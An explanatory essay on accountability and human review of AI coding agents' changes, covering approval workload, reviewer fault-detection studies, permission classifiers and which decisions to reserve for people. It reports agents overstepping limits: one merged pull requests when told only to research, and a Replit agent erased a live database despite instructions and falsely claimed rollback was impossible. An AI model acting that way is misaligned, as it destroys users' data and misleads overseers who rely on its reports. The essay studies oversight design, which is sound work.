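Better records could make things worse for the person they name. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technological system keeps its reputation. The equivalent objection in software is that a company appoints an "accepting authority" so that it has somebody to blame.

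*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an agent that services loans and freezes customers' accounts. A person approves 300 of its proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The book argues that these approvals do not transfer responsibility to the reviewer, because Article 14 requires the company to provide human oversight and data protection law keeps the company accountable. In its view, the approvals are evidence that the oversight failed, and the remedy is to fix the earlier step in which the agent based its plan on an attribute it had inferred about customers.

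Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make the argument for software teams. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to understand it well enough in the time available to answer for it. A decision *D* falls into a responsibility vacuum when it takes effect and no entity *E* has both:

Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

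Whether this happens depends on how *G*, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, compares with *H*, the number that a person can properly verify in that time. Suppose the head of payments can spend six hours a week on acceptance decisions and needs 20 minutes for each. Then *H* is 18 a week. If the shop runs more agents and *G* rises to 90, each decision gets four minutes. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some ratio of *G* to *H*, which varies between teams, review stops working and becomes a ritual in which people approve changes because the checks are green. When something then breaks, the reviewer cites the checks, which rest on an agent's report that it had finished, and nobody in the chain both authorised the change and understood it.

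They also argue that adding automated checks speeds up the slide, because busy reviewers look at the easy-to-read results instead of the code. Better tools or training only postpone it. In their view, a company's only real options are to limit the agents' output to what people can verify, to make someone responsible for a batch or a whole system instead of each change, or to let the system decide and accept liability for the results.

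The paper is purely conceptual, and two of its steps are open to question. First, *G* outgrows *H* only if the shop lets it, because the shop chooses how many agents to run. Second, the paper sets a demanding standard for capacity, which requires access to the primary artifacts, such as the code, and an understanding of how the change could fail. No authorising official could meet that standard alone for a whole federal system, and such officials rely on other people's assessments. An accepting authority can reasonably do the same if each piece of evidence is enough to settle a question that matters. Once tests have shown what three returned mugs should earn, the head of payments can think about the orders that nobody tested. A long row of passed checks with no stated meaning would have the effect that Romanchuk and Bondar fear.

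The core of the objection still holds, because four minutes for each change is too little time for the head of payments to make the decisions they sign for. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives a useful test, which is that an accountable person must have both room for discretion and something to lose. A person in a moral crumple zone fails this test because they have something to lose but no room for discretion.

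Design can supply much of that discretion. The shop can cap the number of decisions it sends to one person and make the rest wait. It can let the head of payments send a change back without having to convince the project manager. If the chief executive reverses a refusal, the chief executive should have to accept the change personally and in writing, so that responsibility moves with the decision. An approval screen with only one usable button gives the approver little knowledge of the change and little causal influence over it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in which an AI system narrowed overseers' choices, recommends that oversight designs support both, because moral responsibility requires them.

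Asking for a human signature does not create these conditions. For *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners at a large industrial company where an agent drafts descriptions of software structure. Eleven rejected output that no person had reviewed, but one warned that polished drafts may tempt reviewers to skip the review. No design can stop a company from blaming the approver. The approver's best protection is a record of their workload and the evidence at the time, which they can produce if asked why the fault got through.

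### Making the record show a person's decision

Most of the practical rules below come from Manji, who has not shown that they work. His agents were still using his account three days after the study ended.

The agent should have its own identity on the platform, so that its actions never appear under a person's name. Vendors handle this differently, so the shop has to check how its tool behaves. According to Farrag and Saber, Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person as co-author, whereas Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the person's GitHub account with a label in the text. Markers that agents add to their own work are a poor substitute because agents may omit them, as happened in some sessions at Bashi AI.

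On GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews, so giving an agent a separate identity does not by itself stop it from approving changes. The rule that counts approvals has to exclude the agent. Manji suggests using a code-owners file, which assigns parts of the code to designated accounts, and a setting that requires an owner's approval. If the file lists only people, agents can still review and comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. Approval from the colleague on another team would also no longer be enough for a change to refunds. The file itself needs a human owner, since an agent that could edit it freely might add itself.

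Only people should hold the credentials needed to give an approval that counts. An agent running on an engineer's laptop may be able to use any account logged in there, regardless of the agent's instructions. The head of payments could approve from a device that runs no agents and confirm with a physical security key. A note in the pull request that reads "approved by the head of payments" is weak evidence of approval if the agent could have written it.

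Agents should have no access to the protection settings either, and a person should log each change and the reason for it. Written instructions are too weak. In August, a Bashi AI session told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. Technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections the company later wrote for its agents. The shop could also run Manji's three-step test every week to reveal merges made while somebody had the rule switched off.

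Finally, the company should state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that a person had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. That meaning is defensible, but an auditor or a new colleague would not guess it. In the workflow that Klatt and colleagues describe, reviewers have a list of tasks to do before they sign an approval table, such as judging the reasons for a design and adding outside references that the agent cannot reach.

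For the shop, the whole arrangement fits on a page:

| | Acceptance of changes to refund amounts |
|---|---|
| Accepting authority | The head of payments |
| Deputy | The payments operations manager, when the head of payments is away |
| Cannot accept | Any agent, and the engineer who started the agent |
| Evidence | The summary for the exact commit, with links to the results |
| Time | Up to 18 decisions a week; further changes wait |
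| Refusal | Stops the release. Only the chief executive can reverse it, by accepting the change in writing. |
| An approval means | "I have read the summary for this commit, including what nobody tested, and I accept the remaining risk for the shop." |

The engineer, not the head of payments, should start the agent. If the shop uses Copilot's agent, GitHub does not count an approval from the person who asked for the change. With another vendor's agent, the shop may have to make sure itself that the requester and the approver are different people. The engineers still review the code, and their verdict goes into the summary as evidence. To have gift-card orders tested first, the head of payments should request changes, because an approval with a comment about gift cards would let the refund rule go live that night.

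## How well do people catch faults when asked to approve?

The head of payments can refuse the refund change, but this protects customers only if someone in that position notices when a change is wrong. The most striking measurement so far is of a smaller decision, whether to approve a single command at a permission prompt.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

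The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

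According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester allowed, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. There was therefore some overlap, but the testers added little mainly because they caught so few commands overall. The combined figure assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a classifier.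 They might instead look harder at the few commands it passed to them, or assume it had already done the checking.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code or customers of their own to protect. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, and a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

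The programmer Simon Willison finds it believable that constant prompts lead people to click without reading. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in April. They report in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that it missed a far higher share of unsafe actions when instructions were deliberately ambiguous, but they caution against comparing their figure with Anthropic's results from ordinary use.

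People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but careful people would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer to the dangerous prompt was known in advance.

It still tested single commands, which people approved in the middle of other work. The head of payments has a summary of the evidence and 20 minutes to read it, which should help. But the danger in a bad command is visible in one line, while a fault in a finished change may be in a tax report that the diff doesn't show.

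### Does anyone look at the finished change?

Estimates of how often people review agents' pull requests vary widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub in 2025. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review and that a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which draws on the same collection, reports human comments on 9,799 of 11,048 pull requests, or 89%. That study covers only closed pull requests in more popular projects, and it counts any human comment, even one that doesn't evaluate the code.

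A low review rate does not necessarily mean that people hold agents to a lower standard. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that 28.9% of agents' pull requests and 34.5% of people's had no review. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes. Counting every human comment as scrutiny would overstate how closely people examined the agents' work.

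Human review of agents' changes also seems to have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent changes in public projects with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for people's changes. However, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The refund shop would count the developer as the author, since it does not let the engineer who started the agent accept the change.

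### How long does review take, and what does it find?

Figures for review time mostly measure waiting, and none of those below measures how many minutes anyone spent reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) relays figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, their median review duration rose by 441.5% and the number of changes they merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, however, found that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's.

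Research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that when people do comment on agents' pull requests, they most often raise functional correctness, meaning whether the code does what it should. Before agents, *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller et al., 2014) found that about three quarters of the changes resulting from code review made the code easier to maintain, and only about a quarter were functional. These counts cover only what reviewers mention, so measuring what they miss requires changes with known faults.

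Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a controlled experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

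This experiment is closer to an acceptance decision than Anthropic's, and it raises a different worry, because the participants who missed defects had often done some checking. Similarly, an engineer at the shop could run the refund service, see it return a sensible amount for one mug and confidently approve the change, even though the old code would pass the same check.

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not help them much in catching faults. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written. When a label falsely attributed a passage to an AI tool, participants looked at it for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But they scanned it no more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. The researchers planted faults to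 make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Reviewers expect to be careful with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They also said they are more likely to withhold approval of AI-written changes if they are still uncertain. The survey could not show whether they act this way when a queue of changes is waiting.

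### Do reviewers become more lenient?

Yu, Jia and colleagues found that approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of each person's experience with agents' changes to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell. The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences.

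A simpler explanation is that the agents improved. All the reviews date from the first seven months of 2025, when vendors were updating their agents, and the study did not measure code quality. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, although the researchers argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would have kept commenting as much as before. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that approvals rose gradually and that the remaining comments were no less specific or varied in their wording, which is consistent with either explanation.

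Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that more agent changes now get a human review, which is consistent with reviewers growing more lenient. Projects may have started reviewing more changes while individual reviewers approved them more readily. Most of the increase in review coverage also came after the leniency data ended.

### Why do people miss faults?

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and stop forming an independent view of the task, is much older than coding agents. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work leaves its human supervisors with less of the experience they need to step in. A 2012 review of medical studies, cited in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. One user interviewed for the study by Dissanayake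 and colleagues said they checked an AI system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

When faults are rare, it is hard to avoid approving changes without reading them carefully. Suppose 4 of the next 200 changes contain a serious fault. An engineer who approves all 200 unread will be right 98% of the time, and if the four faults surface months later, the engineer will have had no earlier warning to look harder. As the agent improves, careful reviewers find faults less often, but the remaining faults may be just as harmful.

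Fatigue makes people worse at catching faults, and adding more approvals can increase it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person 5 requests a day with one that sends 500. The second system's routine requests use up attention needed for the dangerous request, although most people consider that system safer. The fall in the testers' performance after 50 prompts is consistent with this account. Even rested reviewers would sometimes disagree, though. When reviewers in the same study judged the risk of 125 agent actions, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

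An agent's description of its work can also influence what the reader checks. After reading "Refund rounding corrected, no other effects", the head of payments may check refunds and forget the tax report. There is little direct evidence of how often such summaries mislead people who approve code. Duma and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge when their descriptions did not match the code, so reviewers seem to notice some mismatches.

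The closest experiment, a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), gave expert developers reviews written by a language model instead of authors' summaries. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and helped them find more minor problems, but no additional serious ones. The developers also saved no time and felt no more confident. An AI-written guide to a change can therefore increase the number of problems reviewers find without helping them catch more of the serious ones.

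### How many changes can a team read?

When there are too many changes to review, even diligent reviewers can't read them all carefully. Suppose the shop's agents open 40 changes a day and each needs 30 minutes of careful reading. That requires 20 hours of review a day, but if five engineers can each spare two hours, the team has only 10. It can give every change 15 minutes, or it can read 20 properly and leave the other 20 waiting, which would leave 100 changes in the queue after a five-day week.

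To compare the options, suppose that two of the 40 changes contain a serious fault, that 30 minutes of reading catches 70% of such faults, and that 15 minutes catches 40%. These rates are invented:

| How the team spends its 10 hours | Serious faults in the changes it reads | Average number caught a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 40 changes for 15 minutes each | 2 | 0.8 |
| Reads 20 changes, chosen at random, for 30 minutes each | 1 | 0.7 |
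| Reads the 20 riskiest changes for 30 minutes each | 1.8, if it can identify them well | 1.26 |

With these numbers, choosing the right changes to read matters more than choosing between quick and careful reading. The third option depends on knowing where serious faults are likely. It also leaves 20 changes unread. The shop must hold them back, accept them under some other rule, or run fewer agents so that it doesn't create them.

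Honeycomb, a company that sells tools for monitoring software, has merged many more changes without approving any automatically. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026, roughly in line with the number of changes. Human approval did not hold the number of incidents steady, but this does not show that reviewers became less careful, since more changes let more faults through even at the same catch rate.

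### What would help?

The best-supported remedy is to give the reviewer something outside the code to compare it with. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed faults that made a check fail, so a team should turn as many requirements as it can into checks that fail visibly. For example, Finance's comparison of the old and new tax reports exposes a fault that an engineer reading the refund code would probably miss.

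Zietsman offers supporting evidence from AI reviewers. He planted bugs in small functions, and the reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether they could infer the broken rule from the code. For example, an insurance calculation that always divided by 365 was wrong only because the industry's convention required the actual number of days. Each experiment used five functions and no human reviewers, but a person who didn't know the convention would face the same problem.

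The evidence for **fewer and larger decisions** is weaker. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject one because they prefer another approach, so the figures do not show that they catch more faults. For the shop's head of payments, making one decision on the finished refund change is still a better use of time than answering 50 questions about commands.

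Agarwal, Miller and colleagues cite studies from before coding agents which found that a change's size and spread affect both the reviewer's workload and the detection of defects. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a pull request at Google so large that no single reviewer could grasp it. The team tried to split it but produced a chain of smaller changes that depended on each other, and by the end of the week nobody could test the whole. Small changes therefore help most when each one makes sense alone. Splitting a change does not reduce the total amount of code to read, and no study here tests whether splitting an agent's work helps people catch a larger share of faults.

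The goals of making changes smaller and asking for fewer decisions can conflict, because splitting one pull request into five creates five approvals. The shop can avoid this by having engineers review each part and the head of payments decide once, on the outcome of the whole refund change.

Other remedies are reasonable but remain advice. Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes deliberate friction, such as extra steps that keep people engaged, and monitoring for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Boonstra's team introduced quiet hours without approval requests, but she reports no measured effect. The table adds three common suggestions that also lack a direct test on agents' finished changes:

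| Advice only | How the shop might apply it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Put a change with a known fault in the review queue, with a separate block that prevents its merge | Reviewers learn to spot the tests, or the block fails and the fault goes live |
| Workload caps | Stop sending changes to a reviewer after two hours of reading in a day | The queue grows until a manager lifts the cap |
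| Written reasons for approval | Ask the approver which result settled the decision and which risk remains | People paste the same sentence each time or let an agent write it |
| Rotation | Give refund changes to a different engineer each month | The new reviewer knows less about refunds |
| Checks on approval streaks | Have a second person reread one change after every 30 approvals in a row | The streak was justified and the extra reading finds nothing |

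Unlike the rest, planted faults would show the shop how well its own reviewers perform, though learning much from them would take time. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 48% to 85%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish careful reviewers from people who approve everything, but too wide to rank one engineer against another. The planted faults should also resemble the ones the shop fears, such as a changed tax figure, because reviewers who catch an obvious error in a refund formula may still miss a silent one.

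## Which decisions should stay with designated people?

The head of payments has time for 18 decisions a week, so the shop has to choose them carefully. Some belong on a list of reserved decisions, which only a designated person may make, whatever the automated checks show. Each entry needs a reason, because it takes up that person's time and delays somebody's work.

Without a list of decisions reserved for designated people, engineers decide for themselves how much to leave to an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. At the shop, whether anyone looks closely at a payment change could depend on who started the agent.

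### Five grounds for reserving a decision

A decision is a candidate for the list if at least one of these statements is true:

1. Nobody can undo the effect in time.
2. The effect falls on people outside the team.
3. The decision trades one interest against another, and no agreed criterion settles the trade.
4. The decision changes the rules, tests, limits or permissions that apply to other changes.
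5. A law or contract requires a named person to decide.

Some of these, read literally, would reserve almost every decision for designated people, so it helps to apply each one to an example of software work.

Whether a team can undo an effect in time depends on how quickly it can notice and reverse a fault, and how soon the fault hurts someone. If the new refund rule is wrong, engineers can restore the old code in ten minutes. But the service pays about 1,700 refunds a day, so if the first complaint takes three days to arrive, about 5,000 refunds will already have gone out under the wrong rule. A mistake on the help page might also last three days, but correcting the page repairs most of the damage.

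An effect on outsiders is not enough reason by itself to reserve a decision for a designated person, because nearly everything the shop's programmers change reaches a customer eventually. A manager should not have to approve a new button colour, for example. The case for reserving a decision is strong when outsiders could lose something important without knowing that anyone had made a choice. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, describes how such choices go unnoticed in ordinary features. Suppose the agent adds a "reason for return" box to the refund form. It also determines how long the shop keeps the answers, whether they end up in log files, and whether the box works with a blind customer's screen reader. A developer may then approve the pull request without anyone having made these choices deliberately. Cheong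 and colleagues advise teams to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person.

Deciding who keeps the odd cent involved a trade-off between interests. Once finance had made that decision and the head of payments had approved the criterion, software could apply it to a million refunds without further approval. Only the choice of criterion is reserved for designated people, and they need to decide again only when a case like the pack of 30 cards exposes a gap in it.

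Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* that some steps should stay with people however capable agents become. They call a step a non-delegable juncture if the standards for doing it well are themselves an expression of human authority, so that handing it to an agent would dissolve those standards. Their three examples come from qualitative content analysis, a research method that sorts text into categories. People decide which concepts matter in the field, accept or reject each category, and test the finished categories in discussion with others who know the subject. An agent may propose categories, but the software will not apply them until it has a record that people have validated them.

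This reasoning suits the odd cent well. An agent might predict exactly what finance would say, but its prediction would not be the shop's decision. The concept is easy to abuse, since a company could keep any task from agents forever by defining good work as work done by a senior person. Lehle and Kaesmayr do not test the idea empirically, and they say that each new field needs its own analysis. A reasonable safeguard is to require anyone who proposes reserving a decision for a person to name the interests in conflict. They could name the customer's money and the shop's for the odd cent, but would find no such conflict in whether a date function handles leap years.

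Changes to the rules deserve special treatment because one mistake, such as the edited approval setting in Hossen's demonstration, affects every later change. This reason applies mainly to edits that loosen a control. If an agent adds a test and leaves the old ones unchanged, the new test may block good code, but it can't let through anything the old tests would have stopped. The shop could therefore let agents add tests but reserve deletions, edits and exemptions for designated people. Raising the refund service's time limit from 200 to 300 milliseconds would count as loosening, even if the agent describes it as tuning.

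Legal and contractual requirements leave the least room for judgement, but somebody has to read the wording. Staff may say that "the auditors need a human approval" when the audit criterion, like SOC 2's, requires only a controlled process. If the company has promised its clients a second approver, the requirement comes from that promise, which the company can renegotiate.

### When deletion is harmless

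Even deleting data does not always require a designated person's approval. Suppose the agent wants to delete a table called "refunds" from the shop's test system, where a script rebuilds the table from invented orders every night. As long as the agent's credentials cannot reach the live database, the worst result is a lost afternoon of testing, so nobody needs to approve the deletion.

An incident from July 2025 is harder to classify. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community for software founders. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, and the data was recovered.

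The deletion turned out to be reversible, but a person should still have made the decision, because nobody had established beforehand that a restore would work. The agent's opinion that a restore will or won't work is poor evidence. A team no longer needs a person to decide for this reason once it has restored a recent backup as a rehearsal, timed it and checked what was missing.

### What a rollback leaves behind

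Restoring an earlier version of code doesn't undo what the code did while it was running. Programmers can forget this because a repository keeps every earlier version. Suppose the agent tidies the template for the refund email and mixes up two fields, so that each customer receives another customer's name and address. The change goes live at 9:00, and an engineer restores the old template at 9:50. By then 60 emails have gone out, and the recipients still have those names and addresses.

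Money is only slightly easier to recover. The shop can ask a customer to return an overpaid refund, but the customer may ignore the request. Even inside the shop's own systems, restoring the old code may not restore the old state. If the new version has saved refunds in a format that the old version can't read, going back will break the service.

An agent's actions can also have outside effects before there is a finished change to accept. Wu and colleagues note that an agent may expose a password when it reads a file, with no trace of this in the resulting code. Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reserving the merge decision for a designated person doesn't prevent such leaks, so the agent's access needs its own limits.

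Any system that sorts decisions automatically can mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage they could do. The gate depends on that classification being right, and a one-word edit to an email template looks easy to reverse even though emails sent with it can't be recalled. UT Austin's slides classify the effect instead of the edit. Drafting a pull request requires only a notification, while sending an email or deploying code requires a person to approve that exact effect. Destructive acts require two people or an emergency procedure.

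Sometimes the shop can make an irreversible action reversible. It could hold every refund in a queue for a day, so that a fault found within that day causes only a delay. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, and the head of payments would have to decide whether the added protection is worth the wait.

### Nine decisions, with a ground and a person for each

| Decision | Ground for reserving it | Person suited to decide |
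|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal of a change | It trades interests, such as customers' money against the shop's | The manager who owns the result |
| Accepting a known defect | It trades the cost of a repair against harm that usually falls on outsiders | The manager who would have to put that harm right, with an engineer's advice |
| Deleting production data | Nobody can undo it in time, unless the team has rehearsed a restore | The owner of the data and a second person |
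| Releasing login or payment code | Outsiders could lose money or control of their accounts, and a rollback returns neither | The head of security for logins, the head of payments for payments |
| Granting access | It changes permissions | The owner of the system, who must not be the person asking |
| Changing a gate | It changes the rules for later changes | The gate's owner, unless the gate is blocking that person's own work |
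| Certifying the right to contribute code | The project's legal terms require a person | The person who submits the code |
| Fixing a typo | None, unless the text states a price, a deadline or a legal term | Nobody in ordinary cases; the owner of the promise in the others |
| Updating a minor dependency (an outside package) | None in ordinary cases | Nobody, unless the package handles logins, payments or secrets; then the head of security |

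The last two rows need the most care because most of their cases are harmless. Changing "refunds within 3 days" to "refunds within 30 days" adds one character and may correct a typo, but it changes what the shop promises. Package publishers label their own updates "minor" to tell users that their programs will keep working, but the label can't guarantee that.

The person in the third column is often not the one who knows the code best. An engineer can estimate how many customers a known defect will affect, but whoever answers to those customers should decide whether the shop allows it.

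### What existing policies reserve

The Linux kernel project has one of the clearest rules reserving a decision for people. Its document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution. By adding that line, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. According to the document, only humans can legally certify this. The submitter must also review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

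The kernel's maintainers decide separately whether to accept a signed-off change. The sign-off can't show that the person who signed read any of it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer who pushed for the policy promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it. The kernel's instructions for AI-assisted bug-finding reserve a second step for people by forbidding the assistant to send anything itself. This is sensible because nobody can take back an agent's description of a security flaw once it is on a public mailing list.

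On Anthropic's Claude Code team, whether a person must review a change depends on which part of the product it touches, according to two members who spoke to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Changes to important areas, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the product gives its model), need a code owner's approval. Code owners manually review every critical change to the core, while an automated Claude reviewer fully handles some changes to the outer layers. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), who directs the team's engineering, also wants decisions divided by expertise, with lawyers judging risk tolerance, specialists reviewing security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers judging taste.

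Software can easily enforce a rule based on location, because the rule needs only a list of files. But the location of a change is only a rough guide to its effects. At the shop, the rounding code might be in an outer layer that no one considers critical, even though the tax report depends on it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, including those that may create liability, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by opening a database outside its assigned work, and at any boundaries that users set for themselves. Unusual behaviour is a useful addition to the five grounds because it can reveal a risk that nobody listed in advance.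 The framework mostly concerns actions during an agent's work, so a software team has to adapt it to finished changes. For the refund email, the team would have to ask what the new template will send, and to whom.

It is unclear whether Amazon ever required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. In March 2026, after a series of outages at the company, Rogelberg (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that it would introduce this requirement. Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that no incident involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) relays the newspaper's claim that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted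 changes" from a document for the company's meeting on the outages.

Amazon said it made peer review mandatory for production access after a 13-hour interruption of an Amazon Web Services system in December 2025. The Financial Times had linked the interruption to Kiro, the company's coding agent, according to GeekWire. Amazon disputed much of that report and attributed the incident to misconfigured access controls.

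The confirmed rule fits the ground about permissions. The reported rule would fit none of the five grounds, because it depends on who made the change and with what tool. It would require a senior colleague to approve a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction, but would let a senior engineer change payment code alone. Seniority is still relevant to choosing who decides when the effect of a change means that a designated person must.

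### Should a person decide every merge?

Some developers think a person should approve every merge. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, lets agents generate entire code bases while he does something else, but he told IBM that he always makes the commits himself. This forces him to take ownership of what he considers "done". A commit comes before a merge, but his reason applies to both. Someone who skips that step loses track of what the code contains and later has to repair a program they don't understand. Requiring approval for every merge also means that nobody has to sort changes by risk, so a dangerous change can't go through unapproved because it looked harmless.

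Goodhart's own practice shows the weakness of relying on the act of committing code. On a new project, he first commits the agent's code unedited, then refines it piece by piece. This is a sound way to build a prototype, but the first commit is not evidence of the code's quality. He also admits that running three projects at once makes it harder to keep any of them in mind. A team with 40 changes a day and ten hours for review would have the same problem on a larger scale.

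The alternative is to have people decide only high-risk changes, as Monperrus proposes and the Claude Code team increasingly does. The usual reason, which IMDA gives, is that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. The head of payments can spend 20 minutes on a refund rule only if spelling corrections go to someone else or skip human review. This approach depends on sorting changes correctly, because a high-risk change classed as low-risk goes live without the decision it needed. The hidden effects of an email template show how easily that happens.

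The legal scholar Orly Lobel attacks both positions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that lawmakers tend to require a human decision precisely where the stakes are highest, even when the evidence favours the machine. They judge the machine by its failures in absolute terms and don't apply the same standard to people. She would compare the two on six points:

- performance on the desired outcomes, such as accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
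- how widely each can serve people
- how well anyone can explain its decisions
- how easily others can trace and detect its failures
- its prospects for learning and improving
- who is liable

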